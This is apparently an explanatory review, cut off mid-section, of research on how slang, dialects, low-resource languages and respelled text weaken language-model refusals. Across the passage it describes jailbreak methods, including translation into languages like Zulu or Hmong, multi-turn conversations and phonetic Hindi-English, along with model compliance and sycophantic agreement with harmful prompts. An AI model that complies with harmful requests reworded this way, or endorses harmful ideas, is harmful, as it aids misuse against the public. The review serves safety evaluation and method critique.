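The gap is 3.3 times as large and is unlikely to be due to chance. If slang made no difference, a gap this large would appear in about 1 of 1,000 comparisons, or in about 1 of 50 sets of 20 comparisons.

Slang drew the most compliance from GPT-5.5 partly because persuasion no longer worked. The model complied with 17.0% of requests that used persuasion, the same rate as for the original requests, while the two Claude models complied with more than 45%. The published tables give a slang figure only where slang was the worst style, so its effect on the Claude models is unknown. On average, the six writing styles raised compliance by only 0.4 points for Opus and 1.7 for Sonnet. Slang could still have raised compliance as much for Opus as for GPT-5.5, but only if the other five styles averaged about a point below the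 originals.

Slang was also the worst style for one other model in the tables, a version of the small reasoning model VibeThinker-3B that Latif and colleagues had given extra safety training. This version complied with 19.0% of the original requests and 23.4% of the slang ones. The difference could be chance, and the paper notes that the 5.7-point increase it reports for slang doesn't match these rates. Before the extra training, the model did worst on a form of persuasion, complying with 58.8% of those requests.

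Compliance with harmful requests in slang fell from 42% for GPT-4o to 26% for GPT-5.5. Compliance with the original requests fell nearly as much, from 30% to 17%, so the gap narrowed only from 12 points to 9. The later model was safer in slang mainly because it was safer in general. The two teams ran the models under different settings, so small differences between these gaps mean little.

### How much the judge decides

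The slang result for GPT-5.5 rests on one automated judge, a small Mistral model that Xie and colleagues trained on 2,640 replies labelled by people. In their own test, it recognised 93.4% of the replies that gave help and 91.1% of those that didn't. If c is the true compliance rate, then

measured rate = 0.934 × c + 0.089 × (1 − c)

A model that never complied would still score 8.9%. If these error rates applied to GPT-5.5, its true compliance would be about 10% for the originals and 20% for slang. Errors at a constant rate therefore make the effect of slang look smaller than it is.

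The judge could have created the effect only if it made more errors on replies to slang. To account for the whole increase, it would have had to misclassify about 19% of GPT-5.5's harmless replies as helping with the harmful request, twice its usual rate. This is possible if GPT-5.5 answers slang in a chattier style that the judge tends to misclassify. The judge was also trained on replies from much older models, so its error rates on GPT-5.5 may differ from its usual ones.

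A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated only 15 of GPT-5.5's 440 replies to the original requests unsafe (3.4%), far fewer than the Mistral judge did. Only the Mistral judge graded the replies to slang, so it is unclear whether the gap would appear under the stricter definition.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the requests ask for. Five of the 44 topics cover advice that a professional would normally give, such as legal advice, and most of the models in 2024 gave it freely. A model that answered all 50 requests on these topics and refused everything else would have a compliance rate of 11%. The Mistral judge counts any reply that helps with the request as compliance, whereas a judge that rated danger would mark most legal advice as safe. GPT-5.5 answered about 40 more requests when they were written in slang, which is much more worrying if those requests concern weapons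 than if they concern tenancy law, but the averages don't show their topics.

Something other than the model may also have stopped some of the original requests. GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 54 of them, possibly because hidden reasoning used up the 1,024-token limit, and OpenAI's filter blocked another 37. In their main audit, Latif and colleagues counted all 91, about a fifth of the total, as safe, although there was no reply to read. They do not report these counts for the slang requests. If the filter blocked fewer of those, more would have reached the model, and compliance could have risen without any change in how often the model itself refused. That would still be a failure of the product, but the developer would have to fix the filter rather than the safety training.

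### The "dialect jailbreak"

Haq and Saldías (2026) report in *Dialect vs Demographics* that dialect reduced refusals to nearly zero. They gave two models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, more than 2,000 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. A typical one was "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". The requests were harmless, so every refusal was wrong, and fewer refusals would normally count as an improvement.

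The instruction came in six versions. Three were in standard English and introduced the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. The other three gave no identity. One was in standard English, one had features of African American English ("I'ma need some help wif this") and one had features of Singlish ("Eh, I need help with this leh"). The unfinished sentence was always in standard English.

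Qwen never refused, so the refusal results come from Gemma alone. Of Gemma's 13,206 replies, 1,743 failed to do the task. Only 38 were outright refusals, and the other 1,705 were what Haq and Saldías call soft refusals, such as a request for the full prompt. They count these because the user didn't get the sentence they asked for, and because the model asked for clarification much more often after some introductions than others.

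| Instruction | Soft refusals | Outright refusals | Total rate (of 2,201) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English, stated Black identity | 630 | 7 | 28.9% |
| Standard English, stated White identity | 440 | 15 | 20.7% |
| Standard English, stated Singaporean identity | 408 | 6 | 18.8% |
| African American English, no identity | 116 | 3 | 5.4% |
| Plain standard English, no identity | 95 | 5 | 4.5% |
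| Singlish, no identity | 16 | 2 | 0.8% |

The refusal rate was 23.5 percentage points lower for the instruction in African American English than for the one with a stated Black identity, and 24.4 points lower for the one in plain standard English. Removing the introduction that stated the identity therefore accounts for the whole decrease. The refusal rate was 0.9 points higher for African American English than for plain English, a difference small enough to be chance.

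For Singlish, the total fall was 18.0 points, of which 14.3 (79%) came from dropping the introduction. The remaining 3.7 points are too many to be chance, but the study used only one Singlish instruction, so its particular wording could be the cause. The phrase "write one short sentence answer" may have made the task clearer and left less reason to ask for the full prompt. Testing several Singlish instructions would have helped to separate the effect of the dialect from the effect of the wording.

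The paper's headline figure, a 99.88% reduction in the odds of refusal, has the same problem. The statistical analysis groups the plain English instruction with the two dialects under the label "implicit". It therefore compares prompts without an introduction to prompts that introduce the user by race, sex and job, and most of the effect it attributes to dialect comes from leaving out those details.

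The study provides evidence of unequal treatment, since the introductions differed only in the stated identity and the Black identity led to a refusal rate 8 points higher than the White one. It provides almost no evidence that dialect weakens safety training, since the model gave three outright refusals in African American English and five in plain English.

Haq and Saldías also found that replies to prompts in the dialects were slightly more negative about the people described, by 0.006 for African American English and 0.016 for Singlish on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper quotes a statement that a politician was "convicted of corruption charges in 2013" as an example of a blunter reply to dialect, but in its appendix that phrase appears in a reply to the plain English prompt. The researchers leave open whether the effect extends to malicious requests.

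A small test of another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, in December 2025 found no effect of dialect on how well its replies matched human values. The model answered each question ten times in standard English and ten times in African American English, and GPT-4o gave the two sets of replies nearly identical scores. Like the Wikipedia sentences, though, the questions weren't requests for harmful help. One asked how to make money quickly without much effort, which a model can answer badly but doesn't need to refuse.

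Further training could make the same model behave differently depending on the dialect. After training on bad medical advice in standard English, it gave worse answers to many kinds of question, but on most questions the answers were less bad in African American English. A version trained on good advice in standard English and bad advice in African American English behaved considerably worse in African American English, even on questions unrelated to medicine. Refusal could in principle become tied to standard English in the same way, though the ordinary version of this model showed no sign of it on these few questions.

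### What a sound test needs

None of these tests compares harmful and harmless requests that speakers of a dialect wrote themselves. Language models wrote or helped to write all the slang and dialect. Haq and Saldías defend this choice by arguing that free writing by native speakers would vary in ways that have nothing to do with dialect. But a test can control for this variation by having several speakers write each request in both their own dialect and standard English, and having other speakers check that both versions ask for the same thing.

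The standard English rewording matters because paraphrasing alone can get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, as sometimes happened with GPT-4o. Both tests with harmful requests compared slang rewordings with untouched originals, so part of the effect attributed to slang may come from the rewording itself.

The content of the prompts is another reason to involve speakers. In *TukaBench*, prompts that named African people and institutions exposed more failures than direct translations of English prompts. If the same is true of English dialects, converting existing requests word by word will miss some failures. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* wrote 228 of its 400 requests from scratch to cover harms specific to Nigeria, and adapted the rest to local groups and institutions. Two native speakers per language then scored every reply separately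 for harm, helpfulness and comprehension.

Where dialect speakers aren't available, some checks make machine-written dialect more trustworthy. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested the safety filters of image generators rather than chat models, but their design would work for both. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in each of five English dialects, including African American English and Indian English. A different model translated every prompt back into standard English so the researchers could check whether its meaning or harmfulness had changed.

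They also made a control version of each standard prompt by adding random typing errors until it was as far from the original as the dialect version was, according to a model that measures text similarity. If a filter reacts more strongly to the dialect than to the typing errors, strange-looking text in general can't be the cause.

Even with these checks, the set probably lacks some of the most dangerous prompts, which are the most important to include in a safety test. GPT-5.4 refused to rewrite some harmful prompts, and Kim and colleagues kept only those it rewrote in all five dialects. Using human writers would avoid this problem, but they would need clear rules about what they may write and store.

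One filter flagged 16 percentage points more of the harmful prompts in African American English than in standard English, but it also flagged 17 points more of the harmless ones. It was more likely to flag prompts in African American English whether or not they were harmful, and no better at telling the two apart. Without the harmless prompts, the first result would have looked like better protection.

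The same comparison can help to explain a chat model's results:

| Help with harmful requests, compared with standard English | Help with harmless requests, compared with standard English | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More | Same or less | Refusal has not carried over to the dialect |
| More | More | The model refuses less of everything |
| Less | Less | The model understands less or refuses more of everything |
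| Less | Same | The model recognises harm better in the dialect |

Scoring comprehension separately can distinguish the two explanations in the third row. It could also have settled why small models in 2024 complied less with harmful requests written in slang.

The number of requests depends on how small an effect the researchers want to find. Suppose that each request appears in both standard English and a dialect, and that a share q of the requests gets help in one version but not in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ between the two compliance rates, at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

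n = 7.84 × q / δ²

requests. If q is 15%, that means about 470 requests for a difference of 5 points and about 2,900 for a difference of 2 points. A set of 440 is thus large enough for an effect the size of GPT-5.5's, but most of the changes that slang caused in 2024 were too small for it to measure reliably. Asking for several replies to each request reduces the noise from random sampling, but it can't replace a wider range of requests.

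Researchers should also record separately what the model refused, what a filter blocked and what came back empty, and have a second judge grade the replies in both versions. GPT-5.5 already has successors, and its results may not apply to them. Rerunning the 2024 requests would not be enough to test these newer models, because their training data may include those requests or the slang that GPT-4 wrote for them.

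## Refusal in languages with little training data

In 2023, before the tests of slang and dialect, researchers found that translating a harmful request could be enough to make GPT-4 answer it. This worked best in low-resource languages, which have little text in models' training data. A language is commonly counted as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. More recent models seldom fail this way on a single request, but the evidence covers few languages and is hard to interpret because of the quality of the translations.

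### GPT-4 in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put 520 harmful English requests into 12 languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4, translated the replies back into English, and labeled each reply by hand as help, refusal or unclear. The table shows some of the results. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out the unclear replies.

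| Language of the request | Help | Refusal | Unclear | Help as a share of clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Ukrainian | 2% | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| Hindi | 7% | 92% | 2% | 7% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% | 14% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% | 49% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% | 76% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% | 86% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% | 47% |

The last four are the low-resource languages. In Hmong and Guarani, GPT-4 often gave unclear replies, in which it identified the language, translated the request or produced nonsense. These replies made the compliance rate lower for Hmong than for Scots Gaelic, although GPT-4 hardly ever refused in Hmong. If the unclear replies were mostly misunderstandings, the last column roughly measures how often GPT-4 helped once it had understood the request, and by that measure Hmong was the least protected language.

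Yong and colleagues also reported that requests in low-resource languages succeeded 79% of the time. This figure counts a request as successful if GPT-4 helped with it in at least one of the four languages, so it describes someone who tries all four. The average for a single attempt was 35%. Four independent attempts at the measured rates would have given

1 − (0.47 × 0.57 × 0.71 × 0.84) ≈ 84%

which is close to the actual 79%. It is misleading to compare the 79% with the 1% for English, because English had only one attempt per request. Counted in the same way, four widely used languages together reached 11%, although none of them exceeded 7% alone. The effect of translation was still very large, since Zulu alone raised compliance from 1% to 53%.

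Deng and colleagues published similar findings in 2023. Their collection of harmful prompts, MultiJail, covers ten languages and has since become a standard test. They reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful replies to 83% of the prompts in Swahili. A rate that high probably comes from a version of the test that added a malicious instruction to each prompt, so it doesn't measure the effect of translation alone.

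### Single requests to newer models

*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, on MultiJail prompts translated into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu (called Zulu in the GPT-4 study). Only DeepSeek gave harmful replies to more than 10% of the prompts in any language (17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili).

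Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation alone no longer gets past the safeguards of current models. Their results support a large improvement, but not quite the claim that language makes no difference. English had the lowest rate of harmful replies for every model, which would be unlikely if language didn't matter. With only 47 prompts, the test was also too small to detect modest effects. DeepSeek's 17.4% is about eight harmful replies, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%.

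The improvement since 2023 is also hard to measure exactly. The GPT-4 study used different requests, and Marx and Dunaiski compare their Kiswahili results with Deng and colleagues' 83%, which may not be directly comparable. Developers have since released newer models, so these rates may be out of date.

### Long conversations

Marx and Dunaiski found that the same models complied much more often when a harmful request was spread over several messages. They took the user's messages from 55 English conversations, machine-translated them, and sent them one at a time.

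| Language | Lowest compliance rate among the models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% | 83.6% |
| Afrikaans | 60.0% | 78.2% |
| Kiswahili | 41.8% | 70.9% |
| isiXhosa | 21.8% | 58.2% |
| isiZulu | 21.8% | 58.2% |

English was thus among the riskiest languages, partly because the researchers took the scripts from a collection of 537 English conversations in which human testers had already got harmful help from a model. Every script had therefore worked in English at least once, but none had been tried in isiZulu. The test shows that these models were easy to mislead over a long conversation, but it can't show that they were safer in isiZulu.

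The models also gave more irrelevant or nonsensical replies in isiXhosa and isiZulu. Marx and Dunaiski attribute these to poor translation, and report that compliance was higher in languages with better translations (correlations of 0.87 to 0.92). These correlations appear to rest on averages for only four languages. Afrikaans had the best translations, but it is closely related to Dutch and fairly similar to English, so the models probably understood it better anyway.

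To test the effect of translation more directly, the researchers asked native speakers to correct the first message and then continue the conversation themselves, for up to ten messages. They did this with three of the models.

| Language | Automatic script | Native speaker | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
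| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |

Native speakers got more compliance than the automatic attempts did in every language. Marx and Dunaiski take this as confirmation that poor translation had limited the automatic attempts. But compliance also rose by 15 points in English, where nothing had to be translated. Native speakers could adapt to each reply, whereas the script continued regardless of the model's replies. The increases in isiXhosa and isiZulu were no larger than the one in English, so adapting to the model could explain all of them.

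Success also depended on individual skill, with rates ranging from 29% to 79% among the three isiZulu speakers, and there was only one Kiswahili speaker. To isolate the effect of translation, researchers would need to send professional and automatic translations of the same fixed messages and compare the replies.

### What translation does to a safety test

A bad translation can raise or lower the measured compliance rate. If it garbles the request, the model can't help, and the language looks safer than it is. If it turns a dangerous word into a harmless one, the model may answer because it has no reason to refuse. Whether that counts as compliance depends on whether the judge compares the reply with the original request or the translated one.

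Researchers often check a translation by translating it back into English and measuring how similar the result is to the original. Marx and Dunaiski kept only prompts that scored well above the average for their language on three such measures. This removed the worst translations but left only 47 of 314 single prompts and 55 of 537 conversations, and these are probably simpler than the rest. Because each language had its own cut-off, the remaining Afrikaans prompts were still better translated than those in the other languages. The check can also miss errors, since an English word that the software fails to translate comes back unchanged and matches the original.

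A harmful request may become harmless in another country, even when it is translated accurately. Government AI institutes from Asia, Europe, Africa, North America and Australia ran into this problem in a joint test, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. But the Cantonese reviewers judged replies by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so the request was harmless.

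The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. Native speakers checked the translations, and human reviewers made the final decision on whether each reply was safe and relevant. On average, 85% of one model's replies and 74% of the other's were acceptable, and every language came within about 10% to 15% of the English result. Kiswahili was not consistently the worst. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

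This is better evidence than most single-team studies provide. However, the scores are not refusal rates, because the prompts included harmless ones and deliberate attempts to trick the model. The institutes also compared their reviewers' labels with those of an automated judge. The labels differed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, at least as large as the gaps between languages that the test was meant to measure. The judge was wrong most often when a reply began with a warning but then gave harmful information.

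Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, measured refusal without such checks, and the results are unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to refuse about 90% of harmful requests in English, but only 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. The English requests were direct, whereas many of the others were framed as fiction, history or folklore, which could lower refusal in any language. The software recognised refusals mainly by English phrases such as "I can't", so it would usually have counted a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. With only 14 requests per language, the study can't establish how often Gemini refuses in any of them. In the earlier tests by Nigerian speakers, a slightly older Gemini model understood Yoruba well and rarely gave harmful help in it.

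A low compliance rate is also more likely to reflect real refusal in larger models and closed commercial ones than in small models. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* sorted the replies that contained no harmful help. In models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, refusals made up 70% of these replies in English but only 23% to 61% in six other languages. Across all the languages, the share was 55% to 81% in models with 27 to 31 billion parameters and 66% to 92% in closed commercial models. The larger models also identified the goal of a request in low-resource languages much more often than the smaller ones did, so confusion was less often the reason they gave no harmful help.

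### What developers report

Leading developers now include several languages in their safety tests, but their headline figures provide little evidence about low-resource ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports results for harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), 94.7% of replies to harmful requests gave no harmful help, compared with 99.5% with the prompt Anthropic uses on its own website. The model refused none of the harmless requests without the system prompt and 0.3% with it.

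These figures pool the seven languages, which could hide a weakness in one of them. If each language had the same number of requests, an average compliance rate of about 5% could mean 20% in one language and 3% in each of the others. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences between the same seven languages, which makes a large hidden gap less likely. However, all seven have far more written material online than Zulu or Igala.

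Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports a change of about 0.1 percentage points from Gemini 3.0 Pro on its multilingual safety test, but not how often either model failed. OpenAI also tested GPT-5 in multiple languages in 2025, and its card discusses the results by type of forbidden content. To show whether refusal carries over to low-resource languages, developers would have to name the languages and publish separate rates for compliance, refusal and unclear replies.

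### Agreement with harmful prompts

Models can also endorse a harmful idea without giving instructions. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested this in 38 languages. For each prompt they wrote one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, then scored both with the model's own probabilities:

score = average of log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens) over all tokens in the reply

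The researchers counted the model as agreeing if the agreeing reply had the higher score. They used 150 prompts on each of 33 topics, which gave 1,128,600 comparisons across six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. They grouped the languages by how much training data exists for each. The last group has five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that hardly appear in fine-tuning data.

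| Model | Agreement in 19 high-resource languages | In 14 lower-resource languages | In 5 languages almost absent from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 32% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26% | 43% | 45% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37% | 47% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 53% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 27% | 39% |
| Sarvam-M | 21% | 20% | 57% |

Agreement rose by 11 to 36 points between the first group and the last. It rose about as much on dangerous topics, such as illegal activities, as on neutral ones, such as technology. Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training gives no extra protection on dangerous topics in these languages.

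A model that misunderstands the prompts could produce much of the same pattern. If it can't read a prompt, it has to choose between the two replies more or less at random, so its agreement rate moves towards 50%. Most of the rates in the last two columns are no higher than that, and none is above 57%. Such a model would also treat dangerous and neutral topics alike, because it couldn't tell them apart. The researchers used fixed replies to avoid garbled output, which works, but the model still has to understand the prompt.

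Guessing alone doesn't explain why several models agreed with more than 70% of the prompts on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. This may be a real preference for agreeing, or the agreeing replies may use more common words. Scoring the same replies without any prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

The results for Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, show how much coverage matters. Its agreement rate was no higher in the lower-resource group, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, than in the high-resource group, but it nearly tripled in the last group. Shah and colleagues also found that some models agreed more in languages whose words they split into more tokens. They call this causal evidence that splitting words weakens safety, but languages with more splitting also tend to have less training data.

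### Safety instructions that backfire

A safety instruction might even have the opposite effect in another language. For *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), Hiroki Fukui simulated groups of ten AI agents in a residential facility where an authority figure became increasingly coercive. Fukui varied how many agents were instructed to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. Fukui measured the outcome with a "collective pathology" index based on keyword counts. The index rises when agents write more private thoughts or sexual content and falls when they make more protective statements.

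In the first 150 simulations, giving more agents the instruction lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. A further 1,174 simulations covered 16 languages. The instruction worked as intended in eight and had no effect or made the index worse in the other eight. When Fukui repeated the comparison with three different models, the improvement in English appeared in all of them, but the increase in Japanese depended on the model.

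These results are weak evidence about refusal. An agent can raise the index by writing more of its thoughts in brackets, without helping anyone do harm, and each language needed its own keyword lists. The paper also contradicts itself on whether the agents received the instruction in English or in translation. If the Japanese-speaking agents received it in English, the mismatch between languages may have caused the effect. The experiment also tested an instruction in the prompt rather than safety training. It still suggests that developers should test a safety instruction in each language they plan to use it in.

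### How far these results apply to slang

Slang and low-resource languages are both scarce in safety training data, but slang keeps the grammar and most of the words of the standard language, so a model can understand and help with a request in slang more easily than one in an unfamiliar language. The request is also closer to the examples from which the model learned to refuse. Slang should therefore cause fewer unclear replies than Hmong did, and reduce refusal less when the model understands the request. GPT-4's results in Ukrainian show that refusal can carry over almost completely even to a separate language with a different alphabet, if the model was trained on enough text in that language.

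Afrikaans is a better comparison for a dialect than Zulu, because models can draw on what they know of related languages. It makes up only 0.0095% of Common Crawl, the same share as Kiswahili, yet models complied with harmful requests in long conversations at close to the English rate. On single requests, no model's compliance rate exceeded 10%. Both understanding and refusal seem to have carried over to Afrikaans.

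Cantonese shares much of its vocabulary with Mandarin but differs in grammar, and as with many dialects, people mostly speak it rather than write it. In the joint test, reviewers found that only the English reply was unacceptable about as often as only the Cantonese reply was. But the Cantonese prompts covered only privacy and intellectual property, so the test doesn't show how models would respond to more dangerous requests.

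Studies of models' internal activations also suggest that a lack of understanding isn't the only cause of safety failures in low-resource languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) makes this argument in its title. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that an internal direction linked to refusal transfers better from some languages than from others.

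Progress on low-resource languages may not extend to slang. Developers can translate thousands of safety examples into Zulu with existing software, but probably no software can translate them into last month's slang. A language also changes slowly enough for one round of safety training to remain useful for years. On the other hand, a model can answer slang in standard English, the language of most refusals in its training data, whereas it usually answers a Zulu request in Zulu.

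The comparison also depends on how much of its vocabulary a group has replaced. Familiar slang that changes a few words probably behaves more like Afrikaans than Zulu. Hmong is a better comparison for a dense argot that few people write down, because GPT-4 rarely refused in Hmong but gave no clear reply two thirds of the time.

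## What respelling and informal style change inside the model

Researchers can tell from a model's replies whether it refused, but not why. With open models, they can study the activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token while the model processes a message. The model updates these numbers in a series of layers (Llama 3 8B has 32). Comparing the layers can suggest where the model recovers the meaning of a respelled word, where refusal arises and how the model represents informality. Most of this work uses small models, and very little uses English slang.

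### From letters to tokens and back to words

Before the first layer, a program called a tokeniser splits the message into tokens. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pairs in a sample of text until the vocabulary reaches a set size, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 200,000 for GPT-4o. Frequent words usually become single tokens, while rare spellings stay in pieces. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) gives the example of "doing", which may be one token, and "doin", which may become "do" and "in".

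How a tokeniser splits a word depends on the sample of text it was built from. A spelling that never occurs in that sample can't become a single token, so a tokeniser built from medical abstracts will probably break up more chat spellings than one built from tweets. Some tokenisers also separate digits from letters, so they always split "2day" into at least two tokens, however often people write it.

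The tokeniser splits a word the same way when slang gives it a new meaning, as with "cooked", or when dialect grammar uses it in a different construction, as in "she be working". Tokenisation may therefore help explain the effects of respelling, but not those of slang or dialect in general.

Models can often rebuild a word from its pieces. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked whether the activation of the last piece was closer to the whole word than to any other token in the vocabulary. By layer 15 this was true of more than 80% of the words. When typing errors caused the split, the figure was about 40%, although 66% of the misspelled words matched the original in at least one layer.

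Models seem to rebuild a split word in two steps. Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, first gathers information from the word's pieces into its last token. The feedforward part, which processes each token separately, then supplies a representation of the whole word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) says models have to get this computation right on nearly every input, since ordinary text contains many words split into several tokens.

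A model may still understand a word that fails this test from the rest of the message. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, found that neurons in the middle layers do most of the correcting when a typing error requires wider context to fix. These neurons also help with correctly spelled text, so models don't seem to have a separate spelling corrector. Random errors are probably harder for a model than a spelling like "doin", which it will have read many times in pretraining.

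### Phonetic spelling in mixed Hindi and English

Many Hindi speakers type Hindi in Latin letters, mix in English words and spell some of those by sound, such as "dezain" for "design". Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, tested how this affects refusal by writing 460 harmful requests in English, in a Hindi-English mix with standard spelling, and in the same mix with phonetic spellings. All three versions presented the request indirectly, which can itself raise compliance, so the differences between versions matter more than each version's compliance rate.

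| Model | Compliance, English | Compliance, mixed | Compliance, mixed and phonetic | Relevant replies, mixed and phonetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 24% | 50% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 34% | 63% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24% | 65% | 55% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 74% | 68% | 74% |

The last column leaves out refusals. GPT-4o mini and Llama evidently understood the phonetic requests they didn't refuse, since nearly all of those replies were relevant. Gemma and Mistral gave fewer relevant replies, and they complied slightly less often than with standard spelling, probably because they understood less.

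Mixing the languages, before any phonetic spelling, accounted for about half of the total increase for Llama and a third for GPT-4o mini, although the paper's title attributes the increase to the tokeniser. OpenAI's separate moderation classifier was also affected, flagging about 61% of the English prompts but only 7% of the phonetic ones.

The internal evidence comes from Llama alone. Aswal and Jaiswal first estimated how much each token contributed to a refusal. The words that named the harm contributed strongly in English and in the ordinary mix, but the corresponding tokens contributed little in the phonetic version. The researchers chose prompts for which the model had mostly refused the ordinary mix and complied at least half the time with the phonetic version, so they examined only cases where respelling had made a difference. In their published example, one of the important words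 was also translated into Hindi rather than respelled. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025) reports that words naming the harm lose prominence in code-mixed prompts generally, which is further evidence that spelling isn't the only cause.

In a second test, Aswal and Jaiswal trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They trained each probe to separate harmful from harmless English prompts at one layer, then applied it to phonetic prompts without retraining.

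| Part of Llama 3 8B | Accuracy on English | Accuracy on phonetic Hindi-English |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before the first layer | about 99% | about 50% |
| Layers 7 to 17 | about 99% | about 99% |
| Layers 24 to 32 | about 99% | about 50% |

Guessing would give 50%. In the middle layers, whatever separates harmful from harmless English prompts also separates the phonetic ones, but in the last layers it doesn't. Together with the relevant replies, this is the main evidence that meaning can survive respelling while the safety response weakens.

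The probe evidence has weaknesses. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so the probes may have learned to recognise a subject or style rather than harm. The later layers may also represent harm in phonetic text in a way that a probe trained on English can't detect. Without probe results for the ordinary mix, the effect of spelling can't be separated from that of Hindi.

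The researchers then retrained only the layers after layer 17, so that a phonetic prompt would produce activations and outputs like those of its English version. On 521 automatically converted prompts, compliance fell from 46% to 22%, and 91% of the replies that weren't refusals were relevant. The training included no examples labelled as refusals, so the model's existing refusals in English must have carried over to the phonetic prompts. Changing the later layers can therefore restore some refusal, but the paper reports no comparison with retraining the earlier layers, so it doesn't show whether the problem starts in the later ones.

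### Arabic in Latin letters

In *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi*, Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2024) compared Arabic script with the Latin-letter spelling that many young Arabic speakers use in chats. They sent 520 harmful requests to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet and sorted the replies by hand. The ranges in the table cover two versions of the chat spelling.

| Model and spelling | Refusal | Only translated the request | Misunderstanding | Harmful help |
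|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Arabic script | 95% | 0% | 2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4, chat spelling | 17–32% | 11–18% | 46–61% | 3–10% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Arabic script | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, chat spelling | 45–61% | 1–2% | 33–52% | 2–5% |

GPT-4 refused far less often when requests were written in chat spelling, but most of the replies that replaced refusals were misunderstandings or translations. The tendency to refuse probably weakened too, because among replies that either refused or helped, the share that helped rose from 3% to between 17% and 24% for GPT-4, and from 0.2% to between 4% and 7% for Claude.

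The test may exaggerate how badly the models understood real chat spelling. Arabic script normally omits short vowels, and people usually add them when they type in Latin letters, as in "qalam" (pen). Al Ghanim and colleagues converted the text letter by letter, which leaves those vowels out.

These models are also old. *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) sent 500 harmful prompts in Arabic dialects to seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found unsafe replies in only 0.2% to 4.6% of cases. Those rates are approximate because the automated judge agreed with a human on 78% of a sample. The test also compared dialects rather than spellings.

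Compliance rates can depend heavily on how researchers count misunderstandings. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports rates of up to 99% for languages such as Korean and Hindi written in Latin letters, but it counts every coherent reply that isn't a refusal as compliance. By a similar count, GPT-4's rate in Arabic chat spelling would have been 68% to 83% instead of 3% to 10%.

### The refusal direction

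Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. They used 128 requests of each kind and calculated

r = average of h(x) over harmful prompts − average of h(x) over harmless prompts

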